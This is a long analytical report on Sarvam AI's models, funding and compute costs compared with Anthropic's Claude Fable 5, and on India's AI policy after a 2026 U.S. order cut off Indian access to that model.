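Sarvam faces strong competition for those customers. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) described a market already crowded with global companies, where Sarvam was betting on models and services adapted to India. Kumar made a similar case at a financial technology conference in September, saying that India had its own models, access to chips and a growing pool of talent. He expected financial services to drive demand, according to Business Standard's *India will lead in AI adoption,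 scale over next decade* (2026).

Investors had meanwhile concentrated their money in Sarvam. The data firm Tracxn calculated that Sarvam had taken $345 million of the $399 million raised in 2026 by start-ups building AI for Indian languages (Das, 2026, *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports*). The $345 million looks too high for one year, since the June and August money comes to about $308 million, and it is close to the $349 million that Kanchwala gave for all of Sarvam's funding since 2023. Correcting for this would still leave Sarvam with about 85% of the total. India's investors and their foreign partners were in effect already backing a national champion.

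In November Sarvam hired Sashikumar Sreedharan, formerly managing director of Google Cloud in India, as president and chief business officer. Business Today's *Sarvam’s next big bet* (2026) took the appointment as a sign that the company's priorities were shifting, and said Sarvam's bigger test would be turning research into a sustainable global business.

The Financial Times took up the political side of the story that month, under the headline "India pins hopes on AI start-up to avoid becoming 'digital colony'". The last two words are the ones Raghavan had used at the February summit. A Swedish summary of the article, Techkoll's *Sarvam har fått statligt stöd och hämtat 234 miljoner dollar* (2026), emphasised the state support behind Sarvam's effort to build domestic models. (It also listed the source of the last $66 million as unknown, three months after Nvidia and the others had supplied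 it.)

By then, Raghavan's warning had reached a much larger audience than it had in February, but there is less evidence that it had brought Sarvam more business. Sarvam has not named any customer that came to it because of the June order, and the summer and autumn announcements give no revenue figures.

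## Whether Sarvam's models could replace what was cut off

Sarvam offered two large models when Fable 5 went offline, but neither was a good replacement for programming, which made up much of India's Claude use. In the only set of independent tests that covers both companies, Sarvam's larger model got less than a third of Fable 5's score. Sarvam competes much better in Indian languages, speech and scanned documents, but the June 12 order disrupted little of that work.

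### The 30-billion and 105-billion-parameter models

Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B are named for their approximate number of parameters, in billions. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which means their layers contain many small networks ("experts") and use only a few of them for each token. In Sarvam 105B, a router picks eight of 128 experts and one more is always on, according to Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8*, the download page for a compressed version. Each token therefore uses only 10.3 billion parameters in Sarvam 105B and 2.4 billion in Sarvam 30B. The models need little computation for their size, but the computer must still hold all the parameters in memory.

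Sarvam trained the smaller model on 16 trillion tokens and the larger one on 12 trillion. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes training data that included code, web pages, mathematics and specialist texts, with a substantial share devoted to the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. Sarvam then fine-tuned the models on example answers that it had produced and filtered itself. It finished with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that meet written criteria or pass an automatic check, such as code that runs correctly. All the training took place in India, on the Nvidia H100 chips that the IndiaAI Mission subsidised.

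The company's previous model, Sarvam M, was adapted from a model by the French company Mistral. Training the new ones from scratch gave Sarvam some of the in-house knowledge that Kumar had said he wanted. Sarvam published them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them.

### Coding and long agent work

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many developers' models, combines the results into an Intelligence Index. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) put the larger model at 18 and the smaller one at 12. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable 5 at 64.9, the highest score of any model at the time. The company sometimes revises its tests, and by September it had Fable 5 at 62, so the tests may account for a few points of the gap but not most of it.

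| | Sarvam 105B | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 18 (April) | 64.9 (June) |
| GDPval-AA, office work done by AI agents | 773 | 1,932 |
| Context window, in tokens | 128,000 | 1 million |
| Price per million output tokens | ₹25, about $0.26 (late 2026) | $50 (at launch) |

GDPval-AA rates models on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Fable 5 1,159 points above Sarvam 105B. Under the standard Elo formula, that gap means a judge would prefer Fable 5's work about 999 times in 1,000. The two ratings are two months apart, and ratings can drift, but even with half the gap a judge would prefer Fable 5's work about 97 times in 100.

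Anthropic left Claude Opus 4.8 running in June, and an Indian developer who switched to it on June 13 gave up far less than one who switched to Sarvam. On a revised version of the same test, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Fable 5 at 1,818 and Opus 4.8 at 1,638, which implies that Fable 5 would win about three in four comparisons between them.

The coding results explain part of the gap. TerminalBench Hard tests whether a model can complete difficult programming or system tasks using a command line. Sarvam 105B completed 1.5% of them and the smaller Sarvam 30B completed 2.3%. GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open-weight model about the same size as Sarvam 105B, completed 20.5%.

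Sarvam's own figures are better but show the same weakness. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source projects, Sarvam AI reported 45.0% for its larger model and 66.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. Percentages from the two tests aren't comparable, and Sarvam has not published a SWE-Bench Pro score.

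Sarvam 105B is much stronger on short, self-contained problems. It beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 71.7 to 55.9 on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest-style programming puzzles. It also solved six of the eight problems in a February 2026 online contest, held eight months after its training data ended. But Indian IT firms are mostly paid to change large programs that other people wrote, over many steps and without breaking anything, and the model does badly on the tests closest to that work.

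Fable 5 could also take in much more of an old codebase at once. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* put its context window at one million tokens, about eight times Sarvam 105B's. Sarvam's great advantage is price. For the price of one Fable 5 answer, a firm could buy nearly 200 attempts of the same length by Sarvam 105B. That is a good bargain for simple tasks, but not for tasks that Sarvam 105B never completes.

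No comparison exists for security testing, the work that CERT-In and the banks wanted Mythos for. Sarvam's published results don't include a test of finding or exploiting software flaws. The TerminalBench result makes a strong performance on such a test unlikely, since breaking into a system usually takes long sequences of commands. Sarvam plans to aim its next large model partly at coding and cybersecurity, the areas where it has these gaps.

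### Indian languages, speech and documents

Sarvam wrote its own test for Indian languages. It translated 110 English prompts into India's 22 scheduled languages and wrote each translation in both its native script and the Latin letters that many Indians use for text messages, for a total of 4,840 prompts. Google's Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct use of script, usefulness and length, using English reference answers from Claude Opus 4 to help judge usefulness. Sarvam 105B won 90% of the comparisons on average, and 84% of those on science, mathematics and coding.

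These results are encouraging, but Sarvam chose the prompts and the models it compared against. Questions translated from English may differ from what a farmer in Odisha would ask, and an American model may be a poor judge of Santali or Manipuri. Fable 5 did not exist when Sarvam ran the test, and neither company has since published a comparison of their models in Indian languages. Sarvam 105B might write more natural Odia than Fable 5 but still give a worse answer to a hard question.

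Sarvam has a more certain advantage in how its models split text into tokens. Models process text in tokens, and providers charge by the token. Tokenizers designed mainly for English tend to split Indian words into many tokens. A model that needs eight tokens for an Odia word takes four times as many steps to produce it as a model that needs two. Sarvam AI reported that its models needed fewer tokens per word across the 22 languages than other open-source models, with the largest savings in less widely used languages.

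Sarvam sells Saaras, which turns speech into text, and Bulbul, which turns text into speech. It also has Sarvam Vision, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads scanned pages in English and 22 Indian languages. The AI Track's *Indian AI Startup Sarvam Debuts 105B Sovereign Model and Indus Beta* cited Sarvam's report that Vision had outperformed well-known frontier models on document-reading tests. That report dates from February, so it doesn't cover Fable 5 either.

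A bank that wants to read handwritten loan files in Marathi, or an insurer that wants to call customers in Tamil, might well choose Sarvam over Anthropic, but probably few such customers lost anything on June 12. The clearest overlap between the two companies is in public services like Adalat AI's WhatsApp helpline for litigants, which runs on Claude and could perhaps run on a Sarvam model. But the helpline was using Claude months before Fable 5 appeared, so it did not need a replacement in June.

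### The November upgrade

Sarvam released an improved version of its larger model, Sarvam-105B-1711, on November 22. 葉 (2026), in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*, reported that its average score on eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 to 73.9, and its score in Indian languages from 30.1 to 79.1. These scores come from Sarvam's internal testing. They also make the earlier model's 90% win rate in March less impressive, since that model scored only 30.1 on Sarvam's newer language test.

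Sarvam said the upgrade performed about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from Google's line of fast, cheap models, for less than a fifth of the price. *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kumar calling it "one of the best Flash-Lite class models, open or closed." Such a model is useful for a call centre but much less capable than Fable 5. Sarvam's developer guide, *Sarvam-105B*, still gives the March model's benchmark scores beside the new weights.

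Sarvam has released or announced several other models since June. Epoch Builder, the platform it presented in July, offers models of 7 billion and 70 billion parameters that customers can adapt, according to *Sarvam AI Launches Epoch Builder for India-Centric AI Models* (2026). In early November it launched Prism, a version of Sarvam 105B for quick decisions that responds in 44 milliseconds. Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* reported in the summer on the company's most ambitious plan, a model with more than a trillion parameters. In early December Sarvam still called the 105-billion-parameter model its flagship in its guide for developers.

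### What $234 million buys in computing

Any estimate of what Sarvam can train with its June funding rests on assumptions. The simplest is that it spends all $234 million renting H100s at $2.50 an hour each. That would buy 93.6 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 10,700 of the chips continuously for a year. The total would be 117 million GPU-hours at $2 an hour and 58.5 million at $4.

Anthropic doesn't disclose how much computing it used for Fable 5, but Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, one of the leading open-weight models of 2024, took 30.84 million H100-hours. On these assumptions Sarvam could pay for three such runs, but they would match the scale of a model that was two years old when Sarvam raised the money.

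Sarvam also has to pay staff, serve customers and run experiments. If half the money went to training, and a third of that half to the final run of one large model, the run would get 15.6 million GPU-hours, about half of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

It is also far more than Sarvam has used for a single model before. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so Sarvam 105B needed about 6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion, or 7.4 × 10²³ operations. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second. If the chips achieved 40% of that, the main training run took about 520,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.3 million at $2.50 an hour. At that rate, all 4,096 chips could have finished it in under six days.

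The actual computing bill was much larger because it also covered the smaller model, the reinforcement learning and the failed experiments. Faisal put the government's chip subsidy at ₹98.68 crore, a 40% discount. That is almost exactly 40% of the ₹246.72 crore that the Press Information Bureau listed as support for Sarvam, so the bureau's figure is probably the full price of the computing, and Sarvam would have paid most of it.

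The same method gives a rough cost for the planned trillion-parameter model. If about a tenth of its parameters were active at a time, as in Sarvam 105B, and it trained on the same 12 trillion tokens, the main run would need about 5 million GPU-hours, or about $13 million, which Sarvam could afford several times over.

Sarvam may still not get a frontier model for its money. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B is only slightly larger than Sarvam 105B, but it scored 33 on the Intelligence Index in April, almost twice Sarvam 105B's score. Sarvam therefore had a lot to gain from better data and training methods, even without a bigger model. The June funding can pay for the experiments needed to find them, but it's hard to predict how long that will take.

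### What Sarvam takes from abroad

Sarvam designed its models and trained them in India, but it relied heavily on American technology. The H100 chips and the network connecting them came from Nvidia. Nvidia says Sarvam trained its models with Nvidia's NeMo and Megatron-LM software. Nvidia engineers also helped tune the 30-billion-parameter model to run faster on the company's chips, and Sarvam used an Nvidia toolkit to compress the larger model. Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026), published six days after the June 12 order, drew attention to this kind of dependence on foreign chips and software.

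Sarvam used American models in its testing. Besides the language comparisons, it tested its larger model on India's engineering entrance examination. The model can't read images, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote descriptions of the diagrams for it.

On November 16 Sarvam also began selling access to foreign models. Its Token Factory service offers eight models on chips in India, six of them Chinese, including models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026), the launch set off an online backlash. Critics thought a company the government had picked to build an Indian model should not resell Chinese ones. Kumar replied that running models for customers did not conflict with Sarvam training its own, and Sarvam said the service used chips it had procured privately.

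Token Factory protects customers from a foreign cutoff because Sarvam holds copies of the models in India. It also suggests that Sarvam knows many customers want something its own models don't offer. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan warned that a company's secrets are only as safe as the provider that runs its AI models. They complained that India has no mature security standard for such providers, so a customer can't assume that an Indian host is safe.

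Sarvam depends less on foreign companies for cloud services than for hardware. Yotta, which supplied the training chips, is an Indian company, and users can download the models' weights from the Indian government's AIKosh site as well as from the American site Hugging Face. An order to American cloud companies would therefore not cut off India's access to Sarvam's models.

### What American export law can reach

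Chips are the easiest of these imports for Washington to restrict. They are physical goods that Nvidia designs in the United States, and export law already limits their sale to China. Washington could restrict sales of new chips to India without relying on the June 12 order's novel legal theory that using a model counts as exporting it.

The Biden administration came close to capping India's supply of advanced chips. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy the chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely shut out. Each country in the large third group, which included India, could buy at most the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027. Small orders were exempt, and data-centre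 operators that met American security requirements had larger allowances.

Sarvam's training cluster alone would have equalled about 8% of the limit for all of India. The 10,700 chips that $234 million could rent for a year would equal more than 20%.

The Diffusion Rule also restricted the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it didn't restrict open-weight models or stop people abroad from using closed models over the internet. An Indian company could have used Fable 5 under that rule, though it would have had trouble buying a very large number of chips. The June 12 order blocked its use of Fable 5 but did not stop it from buying the chips.

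India's cap never took effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Commerce kept its power over chip exports and could still limit shipments to India with a new rule or an is-informed letter to Nvidia.

Software is harder to restrict. Nvidia publishes Megatron-LM openly, and export regulations generally don't cover published code, so the U.S. government could not easily take away the copy Sarvam uses. It could more plausibly stop Nvidia from supplying proprietary updates or sending engineers to help. If the government cut off Gemini and Claude, Sarvam would lose some testing tools and would have to use open-weight models or people to judge its models' answers.

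U.S. export law has little effect on Sarvam's American investors because it governs goods, software and technology, not the ownership of shares. A separate U.S. rule restricts some investments in Chinese AI companies, but it doesn't cover Indian ones. If American investors refused to join Sarvam's next round, the company would have less to spend on chips and staff, but its existing models would keep running.

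### Losing chips and losing API access

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its customers lost the model the same day. A ban on selling chips to India would take much longer to affect users of Sarvam's models. One version of Sarvam's November model takes up 65 gigabytes and runs on a single Nvidia card with 96 gigabytes of memory. A bank in Lucknow that had already bought the card and downloaded the model would notice nothing on the first day of a ban, and probably nothing for months.

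Sarvam could go on training too, if it could still rent the chips already in India. On the assumptions above, 4,096 H100s could complete the main training run of the trillion-parameter model in about 51 days. (Its subsidised access to the IndiaAI Mission's chips ended in March 2026, so it would have to pay the full price.)

A ban would mainly stop Sarvam from growing. Even without one, the company was so short of chips in February that it put people on a waiting list for its Indus chat app. By June, use of its voice and chat platform was growing quickly. Better software can absorb some of that growth, and Sarvam said the November model produced twice as many tokens per second on one chip as before. But each further doubling of use would require the same improvement again, and rival companies bidding for the same fixed stock of chips would drive up rents. If the price of an hour on an H100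 rose to $5, Sarvam's $234 million would buy half as much computing.

Old chips would also fail and could not be replaced, and each year Indian companies would fall further behind competitors that could buy Nvidia's latest chips. Recovery would also be slow. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after Washington lifted its controls, but a company that regained the right to buy chips would still have to order them, wait for delivery and install them in a data centre. A chip ban as short as the June suspension might only delay a shipment, but one lasting several years could do Sarvam more damage than losing Fable 5 did to any Indian company.

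## What the Indian government did afterwards

The Indian government had been funding AI chips and Indian models for two years when the U.S. issued its June 12 order. Most of India's announcements over the next six months carried out or repeated earlier plans. Press reports directly tied only one new measure to the order, a review of India's AI strategy, and no policy is known to have come from that review.

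### The IndiaAI Mission before June

The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with ₹10,371.92 crore (about $1.1 billion at June 2026 exchange rates) to spend over five years on computing, data sets, training, start-up finance and several other areas. In the official announcement, PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI Mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, the government promised to ensure the "tech sovereignty of India", more than two years before the order.

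The Mission is best known for providing cheap computing. The chips belong to companies such as Yotta, which the government approves as suppliers. The government first invited companies to apply in August 2024, according to an answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. The original target was 10,000 GPUs, and the Press Information Bureau put the total at 38,000 by December 2025.

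Start-ups and researchers apply for time on these chips, and the government pays up to 40% of the cost. In February, the Press Information Bureau (2026) said users paid ₹65 (about $0.68) per chip per hour. At that rate, a start-up that rents 100 chips for 30 days pays ₹4.7 million (about $49,000). If ₹65 already reflects the full 40% discount, the supplier charges about ₹108 an hour and the government adds ₹3.1 million to the start-up's ₹4.7 million.

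Computing takes more than 40% of the Mission's allocation, according to an analysis cited in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026). Sahdev objects that chips get cheaper every year without India's help, and wants the government to spend more on data in India's many languages. The argument is reasonable as long as India can keep buying chips, but it is weaker if Washington might restrict them, because the price would then matter less than the number of chips already in Indian data centres.

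The Mission had also spent very little of its money. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) compared its budgets with its spending:

| Financial year (April to March) | Mission spending, ₹ crore |
|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 19.24 (actual) |
| 2025–26 | 800 (revised down from a budget of 2,000) |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 (budget) |

These sums add up to about ₹1,819 crore. Even if MeitY spends this year's whole budget, the Mission will have used less than a fifth of its money in three of its five years. As early as September 2025, some AI companies wanted the government to double the Mission's funding. In Business Standard's *Push for more AI funds*, an official said the ministry was not considering it, and officials pointed to the large amount still unspent. When the June order came, the government could have spent much more on Indian AI without asking the cabinet for a larger programme.

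### What Sarvam received

Sarvam was one of 12 organisations the government chose to build Indian models, and the Mission helped it mainly with discounted computing. The computing was worth ₹246.72 crore, of which the discount seems to have covered ₹98.68 crore.

At ₹108 an hour, ₹246.72 crore would pay for about 22.8 million GPU-hours, enough to run Sarvam's 4,096 chips for nearly eight months. The estimate is rough because ₹65 is a general price and H100s may cost more than other chips. In July the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told Parliament that the Mission had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, as ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported. That total probably leaves out Sarvam, which by this estimate seems to have used more than twice as many hours.

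In return for the discount, Sarvam issued the government compulsorily convertible debentures, a form of debt that must eventually turn into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, citing The Economic Times, reported on June 25 that the debentures would probably convert during the $300 million funding round and give the government 1% to 2% of the company.

At the round's valuation, ₹98.68 crore would buy only about 0.7% of Sarvam, while ₹246.72 crore would buy about 1.7%. So either the debentures convert at a discount, which is common for this kind of debt, or they cover more than the chip subsidy. News of the stake came 13 days after the American order, but the stake was payment for computing Sarvam had already received.

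### The NITI Aayog review

The government's quickest responses to the order were to seek assurances from Washington and test its own code with other models. It also turned to NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, which had first proposed the IndiaAI Mission.

On June 15, Free Press Journal relayed an Economic Times report, based on an unnamed source, that the government had asked NITI Aayog to find the gaps in India's AI strategy and recommend ways to fill them. The aim was to limit the damage from any future restriction on foreign models. The government would use the recommendations either to expand the Mission or to start a new programme. The report presented the American order as the reason for this work. No other government measure has such a direct link to the order.

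NITI Aayog does not appear to have published any findings since, and no minister is known to have credited the review for a later policy. NITI Aayog may have advised the government privately, but the review would then more likely have shaped an existing plan than created one, because Vaishnaw had been promising a second, larger Mission since January.

The same report said that the Mission's next phase would build more data centres to keep processing in India. This would help banks that must store data locally more than it would have helped Fable 5 customers in June.

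### Chips and models since June

It is hard to find evidence that MeitY sped up its work on Indian frontier models after the order. On July 11, Vaishnaw told industry leaders in Hyderabad that India would expand its computing capacity because this was "the need of the hour". The ministry's statement, quoted in Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026), did not include a chip count.

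Vaishnaw had been much more specific before the order, so the July promise added nothing to the existing plan. In February he announced 20,000 more GPUs. They were due "in the coming weeks" according to Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026), or within six months according to Bizz Buzz's *AI Mission 2.0 to launch soon* (2026). Ten days later he set a target of at least 200,000, more than five times the existing stock, according to Angel One's *India Targets 200,000-GPU Infrastructure to Accelerate AI Mission* (2026).

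The extra chips also seem to have been slow to arrive. In early August, nearly six months after the first announcement, Sahdev still gave the total as just over 38,000. By then the government had ordered an AI system with a capacity of 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 billion billion operations a second, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is roughly the capacity of 1,100 H100s, if the government measured it the way Nvidia usually rates those chips. The system would be useful to researchers but would add only about 3% to the Mission's stock.

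The Mission produced several models in this period. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, launched the first, a video generator called Varya, on June 12, hours before Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic, so it cannot have been a reaction to the order. In reply to domestic sceptics, Krishnan said that India "won't be second to anybody" (The Pioneer, *India won't be second to anybody in developing AI models*, 2026). Varya has 14 billion parameters, and its maker, Avataar.ai, markets it mainly on price, at ₹100 for 211 seconds of video.

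IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) reported two more models on November 4. They were probably EKA-1, from the start-up Soket, and Dhir, from ZenteiQ, because a few days later Business Standard listed both as released. Dhir comes in versions called 2B and 5B, which suggests 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. On November 26 the government launched Chariot-1, a family of models from Chariot Artificial Intelligence, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

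These releases show that the Mission is producing models, but not that the order sped it up. In November, officials spoke of 12 companies, the same number as before the order. They expected several of them, including Gnani, Fractal and Tech Mahindra, to release their models in another 12 to 15 months, in late 2027 or early 2028.

### The November plan to prefer Indian models

On November 9, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported the plan that would most change how the government itself uses AI. Unnamed senior officials said the central government was likely to push for Indian models and agents in critical sectors that the state owns and runs, especially defence and aerospace. One official said this could include asking critical departments in both the central and state governments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models completely.

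This is still a proposal, and the government has issued no rule. The officials spoke of what it was "likely" to do and what the policy "could" include. The only step they described as already taken was that the government had asked some sectors, including defence, to review how they might use models built under the Mission. Private banks, software exporters and start-ups would be free to keep using Claude.

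The plan makes most sense for defence, where some systems must run offline and work on in-house models has already begun. A civilian department has more to lose. The U.S. order cut Indian users off from Fable 5 for less than three weeks, while a ban on foreign frontier models would cut the department off from them for as long as the ban lasted.

If the aim is to prevent a cutoff, the reported wording also excludes more models than it needs to. It would apply to models "developed by non-Indian companies", which presumably includes open-weight models from Alibaba or OpenAI that run on a department's own machines and that Washington could not switch off. A rule based on who holds the copy of a model would protect departments from a cutoff equally well and leave them a much better choice of models. Excluding foreign-built models mainly helps Indian developers such as Sarvam, although it might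 also ease worries about hidden flaws in those models.

One official defended the Indian models, saying that some had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models. The official did not name the models or explain how their capacity was measured. The claim may be true of some narrow tasks, but as a general claim it is hard to reconcile with Artificial Analysis's results, in which Sarvam 105B's April score was about 28% of Fable 5's June score.

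A complete ban would also conflict with what other parts of the government were doing. CERT-In had gained access to Mythos less than a week before the Business Standard report, and NPCI, which runs the UPI payment network, was building on Claude. If the government writes a rule, it will probably need exemptions for work like this. Vaishnaw was still emphasising the use of AI in farming, health care and education, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*, published three days before that report.

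The preference seems to be new since June, although it builds on models the government was already funding. A link to the U.S. order is plausible but unproven. The officials wanted to reduce reliance on foreign technology, which is the lesson many Indians drew from the shutdown, but the Business Standard report does not mention the shutdown. Even without the shutdown, the government would have had a reason to look for users in November, because the models it had paid for were starting to come out.

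### The search for a successor to the Mission

Vaishnaw announced AI Mission 2.0 more than four months before the order. In late January he said the first phase would end in five or six months and the second would have significantly more money (Athrady, 2026, *Centre to roll out India AI Mission 2.0 with bigger funding*). In February he said the second phase would concentrate on research, wider use of AI and more shared computing.

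On that timetable, the new Mission would have followed in the summer. By early December there was still no sign that the cabinet had approved it or given it a budget, so any urgency the U.S. order added had not kept the programme on schedule.

On July 15, the cabinet approved ₹1.27 lakh crore (₹1.27 trillion, or about $13 billion) for Semicon 2.0, the second phase of India's semiconductor programme, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). That is 12 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. The government's reasons included national security and resilient supply chains. The U.S. order probably didn't prompt the programme, because one of this size takes much longer than five weeks to prepare. Semicon 2.0 could eventually reduce India's dependence on imported chips. Open Magazine reported in November that officials were finalising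 a roadmap for an Indian GPU, but that is a very early stage, and Sarvam will need Nvidia's chips for years.

The status of another possible successor is unclear. In late September, the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reported that K.B.S. Sidhu had asked the central government to give Punjab a fair share of its ₹20,000 crore (about $2.1 billion) National Frontier AI and Compute Fund. Such a fund would be nearly twice the size of the whole Mission, and its name suggests the kind of effort Sarvam's founders wanted. However, cabinet approval of so much money would normally bring an official announcement and wide coverage, as it did for Semicon 2.0, and neither seems to have appeared. The fund is best treated as a proposal until the government publishes its terms.

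MeitY has also been slow with smaller steps. On October 8 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, but it had not appeared by December 6. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) linked the delay to recent advances in AI and worldwide concern about their effect on encryption.

The February 2027 national budget, the first since the order, should show whether the government has set aside money for a second Mission and whether MeitY has spent this year's ₹1,000 crore for the first.

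## The argument for Indian-built AI and its rivals

On June 13, Tejasvi Surya, the MP for Bengaluru South and head of the youth wing of India's ruling party, the BJP, said there was "simply no alternative to building sovereign AI capability". He said the American order had made this clearer "than any policy argument ever could", according to IANS's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026).

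Surya went straight from the shutdown to his conclusion. The full argument needs four premises:

1. A foreign government can end India's access to an AI model without notice.
2. Losing access would do India serious harm.
3. Models built in India would prevent that harm.
4. No cheaper remedy would do as well.

The June 12 order is direct evidence that access can end without notice, but much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument for Indian-built AI. Most people who cited it in June focused on the sudden loss of access. The Next Web reported that Aakrit Vaish, whose firm Activate was about to invest in Sarvam, said the suspension "completely changes things" in the debate. The policy expert Prasanto Roy said in the same outlet that "American AI models are bound to American geopolitics". He was right, but an Indian bank could take that as a reason to download a Chinese model just as easily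 as to wait for an Indian one.

### Whether access can end without notice

Indians had some warning before June. In July 2025 Microsoft cut the oil refiner Nayara Energy off from its cloud services, Teams and Outlook, as Business Today recalled after the Anthropic order. In March 2026, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Arun (2026) called for a state-owned Indian AI company in *Trump, Anthropic and the Lesson for India*. The order then showed that Washington could stop a model worldwide with one letter. Forrester pointed out that the law may even bar a supplier in this position from warning its customers.

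A sceptic can answer that this happened once, on doubtful legal grounds, and lasted less than three weeks. It also lost the United States some goodwill. French President Emmanuel Macron said that week that France would not buy models that somebody could switch off overnight, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Washington wants the world to use American AI, so it has a reason not to do this often.

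But even a short suspension can show that the U.S. government has a lasting power to cut off access. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls, and no court has ruled that he lacked the authority to impose them. Even a small yearly risk adds up for a company choosing a long-term supplier. If the chance of another cutoff were 5% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 40%. At 10% a year, it would be about 65%. Nobody can estimate the real risk from a single case, but it would have to be very low before a bank could ignore it.

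The U.S. power to cut off AI models doesn't determine how much India should spend to escape it. India already lives with American power over the dollar, a comparison that the economist Alicia García Herrero and Soumitra Dutta of the Portulans Institute make in ThePrint's *India's best defence against an AI cut-off is a coalition* (2026). They consider dependence on AI harder to hedge, because controls on chips take months to hurt while an order on a model works instantly. That is a good argument for having a backup ready, whether or not it was built in India.

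### Whether losing access would do serious harm

Most of the evidence from June suggests that the order did little harm. Indian IT firms reported no serious damage, and Anthropic's older models kept running. In one of the most vivid complaints, a social media user quoted by Business Today (2026) expected projects due to run on Fable 5 that day to "come to a grinding halt". García Herrero and Dutta wrote that doctors, researchers and developers in more than a hundred countries lost tools that many had built their work around. It is hard to believe that many had done so in the three days the model had been on sale.

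The stronger argument for expecting serious harm is that June was an unusually mild case. The damage from a cutoff depends on how much worse the next available model is, how long the cutoff lasts and how many people rely on the model they lose. In June the next available model was Claude Opus 4.8, which was nearly as good. Suppose that a few years from now Washington bars foreigners from every recent American model for six months, while their American competitors keep access. By then TCS's 50,000 licensed employees may do most of their work with Claude, and the National Payments Corporation may run important services on it.

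This is a forecast, and the order provides little evidence for it beyond showing that such a restriction is possible. It is plausible for software exporters and a few public systems, but less so for India as a whole, where most people don't use Claude.

### Whether Indian-built models would prevent the harm

Sarvam's models stayed available throughout the suspension, and no company is known to have replaced Fable 5 with one of them. The models were far behind Fable 5 in programming, and Sarvam trained them on imported American chips. The Next Web acknowledged that no Indian company was close to matching Fable 5, but argued that the case for sovereign AI had never depended on matching it immediately, because the aim was to have a fallback. In November, Srinivasan (2026) argued similarly in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty* that India should aim to be the country that "cannot be switched off"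 and does not need to win the model race.

However, if India needs only a fallback, it can download one instead of training its own. Open-weight models from China and the United States scored higher than Sarvam 105B on general tests, and a downloaded copy is just as safe from a cutoff.

A downloaded model would not match Fable 5, and getting one that did would cost far more. Mohandas Pai, a former chief financial officer of Infosys, gave the clearest idea of the scale. He called India "way behind" and asked for ₹50,000 crore (about $5 billion) a year for AI and other advanced technology, and a ₹2 lakh crore (₹2 trillion, or about $21 billion) guarantee fund for cloud computing, hardware and chips. Inshorts' *India way behind on AI, needs ₹50,000 cr/yr fund* carried his statement.

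Pai's fund would be roughly 24 times the IndiaAI Mission's average annual budget, which is about ₹2,074 crore based on the five-year total given by the Press Information Bureau. The Next Web greatly understated the increase when it wrote that his plan would quadruple annual spending. The fund would also be three times the yearly average of the government's existing research and innovation fund, which supports several kinds of technology and which Takshashila Institution puts at ₹1 lakh crore over six years.

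The guarantee would cost the government less than its headline figure, because the government would repay lenders only if borrowers failed to. If a tenth of the guaranteed money were lost, the government would pay ₹20,000 crore, nearly twice the Mission's whole budget.

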